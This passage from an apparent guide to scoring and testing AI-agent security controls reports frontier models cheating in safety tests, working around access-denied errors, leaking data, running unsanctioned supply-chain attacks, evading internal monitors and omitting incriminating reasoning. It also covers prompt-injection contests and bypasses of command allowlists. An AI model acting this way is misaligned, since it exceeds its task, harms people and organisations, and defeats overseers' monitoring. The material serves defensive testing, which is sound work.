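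With its limit of $100,000 in any 24 hours, the company could lose up to $1.1 million in 11 days, or about $9 million in 90. The unpaid balances on its orders might stop the losses sooner. Its accountants would probably notice missing money within three months, but they would have no such reason to notice that a competitor had received Brandt's prices.

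## Scoring posture from inventories, settings and checklists

A posture assessment is supposed to find gaps like the unnoticed internet connection in Anthropic's tests before an agent does. The assessor compares the controls an organisation believes it has with evidence of what is in place, usually in five steps:

1. Define the population, meaning the agents that the assessment covers.
2. Choose the controls those agents should have.
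3. Collect evidence about each control on each agent.
4. Judge whether the evidence is good enough.
5. Combine the judgements into a result that someone can act on.

The assessor's choices along the way can move the final score as much as a real change in security.

Each checklist item should be specific enough for an assessor to record it as met, not met, unknown or not applicable. "Code in the Python shell cannot open a connection to any address" is specific enough, but "Limit network access" is too vague. An unknown should count as not met, because otherwise a team could improve its score by not checking. "Not applicable" needs a written reason, since it removes the agent from the calculation.

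SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, lets each organisation set some values, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. A company that scans daily and one that scans yearly could therefore both record the control as met. An outline from NIST (2026) for AI-specific versions of these controls has space in each entry for recommended values and the assumptions behind the control.

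### From a policy document to an observed refusal

Evidence for the same control can be weak or strong. For the accounts-payable agent's shell, it might look like this, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | The design document says that the shell has no network connection | Nobody may have built it that way |
| Setting read by machine | A program reads the microVM's configuration and finds no network device | The code may be running somewhere else, or the setting may have no effect |
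| Observed refusal | A harmless script in the shell tries to reach an outside address and fails | Another route may be open, or someone may change the setting tomorrow |

Checking that a sandbox is switched on is not enough to confirm that it works. On Ubuntu, for example, Claude Code's sandbox can be on while commands still run unconfined. A harmless attempt to write outside the project folder would reveal the problem.

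A company can have a program read every agent's settings each night. Attempting a forbidden action tests only one route on one agent at one moment, so the company can do this less often, including after each change to the harness.

An agent's own account of its controls is weaker than any of this evidence. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends treating such an account as a claim and relying on logs written by the systems that the agent acts on. This also helps when an agent runs on a provider's platform, because the provider holds the trajectory but the company still has the logs of its own identity service, cloud accounts and code repositories. Those logs can show that the company's systems refused a request, but not how well the provider isolates its customers from one another.

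### Four useful measurements

| Measurement | Formula | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | Registered agents found running ÷ all agents found running | Agents that nobody has found are missing from the calculation |
| Coverage of one control | Agents with good evidence of enforcement ÷ agents that need the control | Someone has to decide which agents need it |
| Unused standing privileges | Standing permissions the agent has not used in 90 days ÷ all its standing permissions | A rarely used permission may still be necessary |
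| Age of the last check | Today's date − date of the last check | An average can hide a few very old checks |

A standing privilege is a permission that an agent holds all the time, not just for a single task. If an agent has 40 such permissions and has used 12 of them in the last 90 days, 70% are unused, and its owner can probably remove most of those. The percentage treats all permissions alike, so the owner also needs a list of the unused ones. The owner should remove an unused permission to change suppliers' bank details before 20 unused permissions to read calendars. If the agent needs a permission only at the end of the financial year, the company can grant it then.

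Suppose a much larger company has 120 registered agents, and checked 114 of them yesterday and the other six a year ago. The average check is 19 days old, which sounds fairly recent. Reporting that 5% of the agents have gone more than 30 days without a check, and naming those six, would be more useful.

### Agents missing from the denominator

The larger company requires its agents to use a proxy that allows only approved destinations. It finds that 114 of the 120 registered agents do so:

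114 ÷ 120 = 95%.

It then searches its bills, network traffic and credential logs, and finds 80 unregistered agents. None of them uses the proxy, so coverage is really

114 ÷ 200 = 57%.

No agent became less secure during the search. The 95% figure was correct for registered agents but was a poor estimate of coverage across the company. If the company had found the 80 agents but not yet checked them, it would have known only that coverage was between 57% and 97%.

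The same search can help estimate how many agents are still missing. Suppose all 120 registered agents were running and the search found 90 of them, or 75%. If it also found 75% of the unregistered agents, there are about 107 of those, and it missed 27. Coverage would then be about 50%. The true figure could well be lower, because an employee who didn't register an agent may also have paid for it with a personal account and run it outside the company's network.

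A manager whose bonus depends on the percentage has a reason not to look for agents at all. The company can reduce this problem by having one team look for agents and another secure them, and by crediting the first team for each new agent it finds.

### When 90% is worse than 70%

Suppose the company checks ten controls on each agent and gives them equal weight. Seven are technical, including egress control, and three require documents: a data-flow diagram, a written risk review and a training record for the agent's users. An agent that lacks only egress control scores 90%, while one that lacks only the three documents scores 70%.

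If both agents read confidential records and text from strangers, an attacker could steal data through the first much more easily than through the second. The missing documents may cause trouble later, for example when an investigator needs the diagram, but they don't give an attacker a way to take data out of the company.

The company could instead set minimum requirements for an agent to go live. It could also weight each control by the harm it helps prevent. The table gives egress control 28 points, the other six technical controls 11 each, and the documents two each, for a total of 100.

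| Method | Agent without egress control | Agent without the three documents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90% | 70% |
| Egress control as a minimum requirement | Fails | Passes |
| Weights based on harm | 72% | 94% |

The weighted score puts the agents in a more sensible order, but the order depends on the weights. The agent without egress control scores lower only if that control has more than three times the weight of one document. The weights should also differ between agents, since egress control matters much less for an agent that reads only public information. A weighted average still lets strengths elsewhere make up for a dangerous gap, so a score of 72% might look good enough to someone who doesn't know which control is missing.

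Controls can also depend on one another. A proxy does little without a firewall, but a checklist that counted them separately would give half marks for a proxy alone. A better checklist would combine them into one requirement, that no connection can bypass the proxy.

Minimum requirements avoid these problems but lose detail. An agent that narrowly misses one requirement fails just like an agent that misses six, so the company still needs the individual results to plan repairs. Averaging across agents can also hide a poorly secured one. If 119 agents score 100% and the agent that controls the bank account scores 10%, the company's average is 99.25%.

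For most companies, minimum requirements are the best basis for deciding whether an agent may run. Percentages for individual controls can then show where work remains. The company should report each agent's results together with the most harm that agent could cause, because meeting every requirement means something different for a calendar assistant than for an agent that can pay out $100,000 a day.

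### Drift and gaming

A score can become wrong even if no one at the company changes the agent, for example when a supplier changes a default, as Anthropic did with auto mode. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Omar Khawaja of the data company Databricks warns that AI components change constantly, while existing security controls are designed for components that stay the same.

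This gradual departure from the assessed state is called drift. If a setting changes at a random time between yearly checks, the change will go unnoticed for six months on average. Checking the setting daily reduces the average to half a day. The company can also require a new check whenever the model, harness, tools or permissions change, and let the old result expire if nobody does one.

People can also raise a score without improving security. A team whose agent lacks only egress control meets nine of ten requirements. If the team adds ten required documents to the checklist and writes them all, it meets 19 of 20 and its score rises from 90% to 95%. It could also raise the score by marking difficult controls "not applicable" or by labeling a troublesome agent a pilot project to exclude it from the assessment.

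None of this has to be dishonest, since checklists grow for good reasons and some controls really don't apply. To keep scores comparable, the company can recalculate last quarter's score whenever it changes the population or the controls. Someone outside the agent's team should approve exceptions and give each an end date.

### How OWASP scores a vulnerability

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has developed a scoring system for vulnerabilities in agents. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March. The system starts with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and adds points for what the agent could do with the flaw.

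The assessor rates ten characteristics of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. The accounts-payable agent would get 1 for autonomy, because it makes payments without a person's approval. It would get 0.5 for tools, since the company restricts them tightly, and 0 for changing identity, because it always acts under the same one. Suppose its ten ratings add up to 6 and it has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0. A working demonstration of an attack exists, for which OWASP applies a multiplier of 0.97. The agent's characteristics then add

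(10 − 6.0) × (6 ÷ 10) × 0.97 ≈ 2.33.

The sum of 8.33 is then multiplied by a factor for the controls already in place:

| Controls in place | Factor | Final score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or weak ones | 1.00 | 8.3 | High |
| Incomplete, unreliable or untested | 0.83 | 6.9 | Medium |
| Effective, tested and consistently enforceable | 0.67 | 5.6 | Medium |

OWASP recommends comparing severity bands and ignoring small differences in the score. In this example, a tested control would therefore put the flaw in the same band as an untested one. More troublingly, a company could remove every flaw from the critical band by claiming partial controls, because "Critical" starts at 9.0 and the highest possible score with a factor of 0.83 is 8.3.

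The document also says to use 1.0 unless the assessor can demonstrate effective, validated controls. Assessors should follow that stricter wording, even though the definition of partial controls includes untested ones. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their controls work.

OWASP warns against averaging scores from different flaws. The scores rank flaws, but a step from 5 to 6 does not represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. The ten ratings in the formula have a similar weakness because they count equally. An agent's ability to take instructions in ordinary language adds as much to the score as its ability to change its own tools.

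The breakdown can still guide repairs. In one of OWASP's examples, a flaw with a CVSS score of only 2.1 receives a final score of 7.1 because of what the agent can do. OWASP advises restricting such an agent, since patching the flaw alone would not reduce the risk much.

OWASP's system rates one flaw in one agent, so it doesn't measure how many of a company's agents have egress control. To choose controls, an assessor can use the scoring document's list of ten core risks or OWASP's top ten risks for agentic applications, which the document maps to that list. MAESTRO, a model from the Cloud Security Alliance, can also help. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying AI model to the other agents the system deals with, and the assessor can check whether any layer has no controls. MAESTRO does not affect the OWASP score.

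### Certificates and posture tools

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a certification for companies that sell agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, an annual audit and quarterly technical tests. Zeno.FM's notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC and its first auditor, list three kinds of evidence: policies, reviews of technical controls, and thousands of simulated attacks.

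This is stronger evidence than a checklist of documents, but its value depends on what the auditor examined. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which tools and data flows to include. If the invented company buys an invoice agent with a certificate, it should check that the audit covered the version with a Python shell. Zeltser also points out that policies alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

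AIUC wrote the requirements, and it also accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Schellman, one of the auditors, says that AIUC also helps vendors close gaps before the tests. Schellman acts only as an independent assessor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar division of work, in which BSI audits policies, processes and operational controls.

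Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if a certified agent caused harm. That gives AIUC a reason to be strict, but only for losses its policies cover. A supplier whose prices leak may never find out, and so may never make a claim. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, who bears none of the insurance losses.

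ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Accredited bodies certify organisations against it, so it has more outside oversight than AIUC-1. But the certificate covers the management system, not the behaviour of any agent. A vendor could have clear responsibilities and regular risk reviews and still sell an agent that sends data to any address. Zeltser recommends looking for both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates.

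Commercial posture tools connect to a company's cloud accounts, identity services and business applications and read the settings directly. *Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) explains how some tools turn these settings into database tables, so that an analyst can look up which accounts lack a particular protection. The three researchers work for Sola Security, a company in this business.

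Accounts are hard to match across systems. The accounts-payable agent may have one name in the identity service, another in the ledger and a third at the bank, with nothing to connect them. A tool that treats these accounts as unrelated could miss that one agent can read invoices, change supplier records and make payments. Tables also make indirect access hard to see, such as when the agent's group belongs to another group that has permission to edit the ledger.

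Engelberg and colleagues built their benchmark to test AI agents that answer questions about posture. They froze a copy of an invented organisation's settings so that each question would have a fixed correct answer. They scored each aspect of an agent's performance separately because a single number would hide the source of a failure. A posture report for a real company also benefits from separate scores, and it should carry a date because the company's settings will keep changing.

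| Scheme | What it assesses | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's scoring system | One flaw in one agent | An assessor's ratings, with tests for the largest reduction | Score from 0 to 10 |
| AIUC-1 | An agent that the vendor selects | Policies, technical reviews and simulated attacks | Certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Audit by an accredited body | Certificate |
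| Commercial posture tools | Accounts, permissions and settings in connected systems | Settings read by machine | Findings about individual settings |

### NIST's unfinished agent controls

NIST has published several documents about agents, but not yet a set of agent controls that a company could assess itself against. In January, NIST used its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to ask the public how to assess the security of a particular agent system. TPI counted more than 80 substantive replies. Most of these respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks, and several pointed out that standards for logging and monitoring were underdeveloped.

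In May, NIST published AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents, and they asked for guidance on putting the principles into practice. The report records opinions rather than requirements, so a company cannot comply with it.

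NIST's project to adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI is the most likely to produce a checklist. An adapted set of controls is called an overlay. On 20 October, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among its planned use cases but includes no draft for either.

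A draft of the agent volume may take some time. In the January outline, NIST placed it last of five and aimed to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, but in October the project page still had only the outline for predictive AI.

Even the finished overlays will not be a complete checklist, because the outline assumes an organisation has already put in place NIST's standard controls for systems of moderate importance, and adds only what AI requires. NIST also says organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them, so a vendor's statement that it "uses the NIST overlays" will mean little without a list of the controls it chose.

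A company can start with the existing catalogue. The outline's examples include limiting permissions to what a task needs, preventing data from leaving and recording a baseline configuration, which all apply to agents too. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft, may help the company decide the order of work. It gives each security outcome a priority from 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

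On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, but companies that deploy them may also use them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the document defines a "control incident" as significant action that an agent takes without anyone's instruction. An action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed by the attacker, so it falls outside the definition.

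The distinction makes sense for a developer studying how its models behave, but it would be a poor basis for a company's incident count. The invented company could lose $100,000 to a malicious invoice and still report no control incidents. A company should count all harmful effects and record their causes separately.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, develop guidance on incidents involving agents and examine how logging should change. TPI expects voluntary NIST standards to influence negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance. If so, companies may need to document their choices well before any overlay becomes mandatory.

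### What companies report about themselves

Companies often use survey figures to judge whether their own scores are normal. The Help Net Security article reports several such figures from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium. Of the organisations surveyed, 80% reported risky agent behaviour, such as unauthorised access or improper exposure of data. Only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into agents' permissions, tool use or data access.

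These are self-reports, and a group connected with a certification for agents has an interest in publicising them. The article gives no sample sizes or question wording, so it is unclear whether the respondents resemble companies in general. It also does not explain how serious an event had to be to count as risky behaviour, so an organisation with one minor event among 500 agents may count the same as one that loses data every week.

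Companies with good monitoring notice more harmful events, so if two companies have the same number and only one keeps proper logs, that company will report the worse record. The question about visibility can make a company with poor monitoring look better than it is. Before its search, the larger company with 120 registered agents could honestly have said that it had complete visibility, because it didn't know about the other 80.

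The briefing also estimates that the average enterprise has 1,200 unofficial AI applications and reports that 86% of organisations have no visibility into their AI data flows. Organisations that cannot see these flows are unlikely to know how many applications they have, so the estimate needs a source other than their own answers. The count would also include applications that are not agents, such as a chatbot with no tools that an employee uses to rewrite emails.

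A more useful survey would ask for numbers that someone could check, such as how many unregistered agents the company found in its last search, when that search took place, and how many agents the company had seen fail to make a forbidden connection. It would also report results separately by company size and by what the agents could do.

Surveys of this kind still could not show whether a better score leads to fewer incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford research lab that contributed to the briefing, told Help Net Security that no large, long-term study has compared incident rates between organisations with specific technical controls and those with broader governance frameworks. He expects technical controls to help, as multi-factor authentication did in conventional security. The comparison is reasonable, but multi-factor authentication does much the same job in every company,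 while the effect of an agent's controls depends heavily on its tools and the data it can reach.

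## Testing whether the controls hold

Even without long-term studies of incident rates, a company can test whether its own controls stop what they are supposed to stop. A sensible plan starts with the cheapest tests:

1. Attempt a harmless version of each forbidden action and confirm that a control refuses it.
2. Give the agent ordinary tasks and count the actions that go beyond them.
3. Put hostile text in the material the agent reads.
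4. Check that alerts reach someone who can stop the agent.
5. Repeat the tests after any change of model, tool or setting.

Tests can do damage, so the company should run them on a copy of the system, with invented suppliers and a bank account that holds no real money. According to AISI, the July incident in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations began as a routine evaluation.

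### Harmless violations at each boundary

A planted violation is a harmless imitation of a forbidden action. The tester should send it directly to the control rather than ask the model to attempt it, because a well-behaved model may refuse and leave the control untested, as happened in many attempts during Uchibeke's contest.

A request can also fail for reasons unrelated to the control being tested. If a script in the Python shell can't reach an outside address, the firewall may have blocked it, or the address may be down. Each attempted violation therefore needs to be paired with a request that should succeed. The paired request also helps detect a control that refuses everything.

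| Control | Planted violation | Evidence of refusal | Companion request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell's network block | Contact a test server that the company runs | The server records no connection | An ordinary computer reaches the server |
| Mailbox's recipient check | Email an unlisted test address | Nothing arrives | An email to a listed test supplier arrives |
| Payment cap | Request $5,000.01 | The test bank receives no instruction | A valid $5,000 payment goes through |
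| Token expiry | Read the ledger with an expired token | The ledger returns no data | A fresh token works |

The tester should try every route in the inventory, including internal services that have their own internet access. A fixed rule returns the same result for the same request, so repeating a test 300 times adds little. Controls that keep a running total, such as a spending limit, also need a test with two payments made at the same moment. Models are less predictable, so tests of the agent's behaviour need many trials.

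### Ordinary tasks with room to go wrong

For the second step, the hypothetical company could replay 300 past invoices. Some should have damaged attachments or missing order numbers, since impossible tasks played a large part in the OpenAI incident. Before the test, someone who knows the work lists the effects allowed for each invoice. The tester then compares that list with the gateway, mail server and ledger records, and reports the number of runs with effects not on the list, along with the total number of runs.

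In AISI's cyber tests, which had clear rules, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. With that many runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 18%. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, so the differences between the three models may be due to chance. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%.

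Office work gives an agent other ways to overstep. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in realistic email, browsing, sales and project-management applications. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complex, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a policy telling the model when to ask the user for confirmation:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
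|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra did much better than its predecessor. For a company whose agent pays invoices, the 4.3% rate for unauthorised transactions matters more than the overall rate of 3.0%. The policy, an advisory control, made no useful difference to how often Astra leaked data. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on routine invoices.

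The company should also watch what the agent does after a control blocks it. In another of OpenAI's tests, where the model ran into a barrier such as an access-denied error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. An agent that keeps trying is more likely to find a way past the controls that the planted violations didn't test.

OpenAI also simulated Astra's use on tasks from its own engineers. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 higher-severity flags in 54,218 tasks for Astra (about one per 1,600) and 73 for Sol (about one per 740). The flagged cases included reading Slack messages with a service's credential and bypassing a production safeguard.

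The gap is too large to be chance, but it may overstate the improvement. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's written reasoning, and it reports elsewhere in the system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. A company can reduce this problem by counting the effects of an agent's actions in its own systems.

### How much a clean result proves

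Suppose the company's agent completes all 300 test invoices without going out of scope. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true failure rate p is about 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 trials is about 5%. A higher rate would give this result less than one time in 20, so a company that sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

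| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this would allow in 2,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

A perfect score on 300 invoices is therefore compatible with 20 failures a day. If one of the 300 trials fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the company would need 473 trials in total, with no other failures, to bring it back to 1%. The company should fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the agent seem safer than it is. Testers who want to stop early need a method designed for it, such as AISI's optstop tool, which continues testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

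A low failure rate gives less comfort when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt to bypass a control has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. If the rate is one in 10,000, that chance falls to 1%, but showing that the rate is that low takes about 30,000 trials without a successful bypass.

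Computing for 30,000 trials may be affordable, at $3,000 if each run costs ten cents. Writing 30,000 different attacks is much harder, so a tester may be tempted to reuse a few. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten malicious emails sent 30 times each. If an email's wording almost entirely determines whether it works, the company has effectively run only ten trials, and the upper limit is about 26% rather than 1%.

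An attacker can also use an attack unlike any of the ten emails. The calculation covers only the kind of trial that was run, and repeating the trials doesn't extend it to attacks the tester didn't think of.

### Hostile content and attackers who adapt

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests on an agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to prompt injection. The agent worked in simulated offices, banks and other settings, where some of the data contained instructions for a malicious task. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

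Testers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks against this model. They developed the attacks on one set of office tasks and measured them on another, so the result did not depend on tailoring an attack to the task it was tested on. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other simulated settings, which the testers had not used for development. The model is long out of date, but the experiment shows that testing with old attacks can badly underestimate the risk.

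CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times on five malicious tasks, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked. The 80% figure therefore suggests that some attacks nearly always worked and others hardly ever did. An average hides this difference. It also hides differences in harm, such as between sending a harmless email and running a malicious program. The invented company should therefore report hijacked payments separately from leaked prices.

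Public contests bring in many more attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

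Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success. The risk to a company may be higher than this, because the 0.5% includes all the participants' failed experiments, and an attacker who has found a working attack can reuse it.

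In other respects the contest favoured the attackers. They could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause, although they couldn't continue the attack after the agent replied. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Skilled participants also spread their effort unevenly across models, so small differences between the models' results mean little.

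CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. If the invented company runs a cheap model, its tests should include attacks that have beaten stronger models.

The newest models are considerably better at resisting prompt injection. On OpenAI's internal test with an automated attacker, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for Sol. But on a set of 1,810 successful attacks selected from Gray Swan's 2026 contests, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. A buyer who saw only the 99.79% figure could easily think prompt injection was solved.

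The 8.5% average isn't enough to predict what would happen after 100 attempts. If every attempt had about a 0.6% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time, but the figure would stay near 8.5% if attacks almost always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest. The attacks also came from earlier contests, and participants had not adapted them to Astra.

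Products that filter out hostile text need the same scepticism. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which adaptive attacks succeeded half the time against eight defences built for indirect prompt injection. The 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* did even worse. A vendor's test is convincing only if the attackers knew about the defence and had time to work on it.

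The company can partly avoid this problem by assuming that the attack on the model succeeds. The tester replaces the model with a script that requests the most harmful payments and emails it can, and records which ones the gateway and mailbox allow. This shows what a hijacked agent could complete, which is the result the company most needs, but not how often an attacker would hijack the agent. In any case, the tester should report hijacked runs separately from harmful actions that were completed, so that improvements in the model do not hide a broken gateway.

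### What testers found in working systems

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM tested two agent products whose controls nobody had tested in this way. The first product helped developers fix bugs in their code. Its team treated a developer's request to look at a bug report as consent to everything the product did next. The researchers found that someone without permission to change the code could write a report that manipulated the proposed fix, and that the hostile text could be invisible to the developer who approved the request.

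The same product checked commands against lists of allowed and forbidden ones. The testers got past the lists and ran their own code on the server, where they could reach stored copies of other customers' code. Access to the product's source code saved them time, but they say a determined attacker could have worked out much the same information from outside.

The second product let customers build agents, and its developers expected customers to add their own safeguards before serious use. Code in its container could connect to any outside address, and files remained after a session ended, so one user might see another's data. A tester could have found both faults in minutes by attempting a harmless outside connection, and by leaving a marker file in one session and looking for it in another.

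The recurring weaknesses in the agents that NVIDIA's testers exploited were open access, exposed credentials, tools that could run arbitrary code, and a lack of limits on outgoing connections.

The most common protection was an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. The testers routinely got past both. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many withstood the tests, so a company can't use the findings to estimate how likely its own agent is to have these faults. The findings are still a good guide to what to check first, and IBM's results support them.

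The IBM testers also noticed that the first product's output included details of what it had done even when an attack failed. Since anyone could use the product, an attacker could refine an attack on a private project before trying it on a valuable one. The company that owned that project might see only one attempt, so a low number of failed attacks in its logs would not mean that nobody was trying.

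### Whether an alert reaches someone who can stop the agent

The fourth step tests the monitor and the analysts who use it. The invented company could plant 20 violations in the agent's records over a month, at different times of day, without telling them when. Some should be obvious, such as a connection attempt from the shell, and others should look like normal work, such as an email that sends one supplier's prices to another.

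If the monitor catches 18 of 20 violations, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With so few trials, the monitor could be missing nearly a third of violations or hardly any. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to roughly 85% to 94%.

The range is also valid only if the planted violations resemble real ones. If all 20 were connection attempts, the test would not show whether the monitor can find leaked prices. Testers tend to plant violations that the people who wrote the monitor's rules may also have thought of, so it helps if somebody else chooses the violations.

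An alert does nothing until somebody acts on it, so the company should follow each violation to the end:

| Stage | Violations that got this far |
|---|---|
| Planted | 20 |
| Monitor raised an alert | 18 |
| An analyst opened the alert within 20 minutes | 15 |
| Someone stopped the run before the effect was complete | 12 |

The monitor's recall is 90%, but the company stopped only 60% of the violations in time, with a range of about 36% to 81%. A better monitor could help stop at most the two violations this one missed. The alerts for the other six unstopped violations reached a person too late or reached someone who couldn't stop the run.

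Testing this requires actually stopping the agent. In June, OpenAI's responders received a correct alert but let the evaluation continue. A test that ended when they opened the alert would have counted that as a success. In AISI's July incident, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system, and the team running the evaluation started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. It probably helped that the team controlled the test and knew what the agent was supposed to be doing. The invented company should find out whether the analyst on duty at 3 a.m. on a Sunday can close the gateway or must first wake someone who can.

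### Repeating the tests after a change

Test results apply to the combination of model, harness, tools and settings that the company tested. If the company raises the payment cap, it can rerun the gateway tests in a few minutes. If it adds a tool, it needs new tests with planted violations and with hostile text in the tool's replies. Changing the model can change almost every result that depends on the agent's behaviour, including the monitor's recall.

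Astra improved on Sol in nearly every test in its system card, but in September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people will install. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a pre-release version attacked targets outside its task this way in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

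AISI ran its tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and against simulated targets, so an ordinary customer should not expect a rate anywhere near 29%. But a company that had replaced Sol with Astra because of Astra's better average scores, without running its own tests, could have missed a type of behaviour that had become more common. Socket reports a smaller example from OpenAI's simulated engineering tasks, where Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials even though the total number of flags fell.

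Monitors can also become less accurate when the model changes. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Those instructions make the test harsher than normal use, but the result shows why a monitor that caught 18 out of 20 attempts with last year's model can't be assumed to do as well with this year's.

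A company that rents its model may not know exactly when the model changes. It can ask the provider for a fixed version and run a small set of tests every night in case something changes without notice. A nightly set of 30 trials would be too small to detect a rise in failures from 0.1% to 1%, but it would quickly show that a sandbox had stopped starting or a gateway had stopped responding.

### Who should do the testing

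The company's own staff already know the systems and can run the planted violations every night. They may also share the developers' assumptions, and their manager may not welcome a bad result. An outside firm brings new attacks and has less reason to protect the design, but the client chooses the firm, pays it and decides what it may test.

Contracted testers often work on a copy of the system or through its public interface. Charnock and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to check whether the copy matches what the organisation runs. They recommend that companies developing frontier AI use embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work.

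| Assessor | Access | Independence | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Live systems, at any time | Low, since the employer controls the scope and the careers | Frequent checks and retests |
| Contracted tester | What the contract allows, often a copy | Moderate, since the client pays and may control the report | New attacks on a defined system |
| Embedded outside assessor | Live systems, staff and internal documents | Potentially high, if the assessor controls the findings | Monitoring, permissions and the response to alerts |

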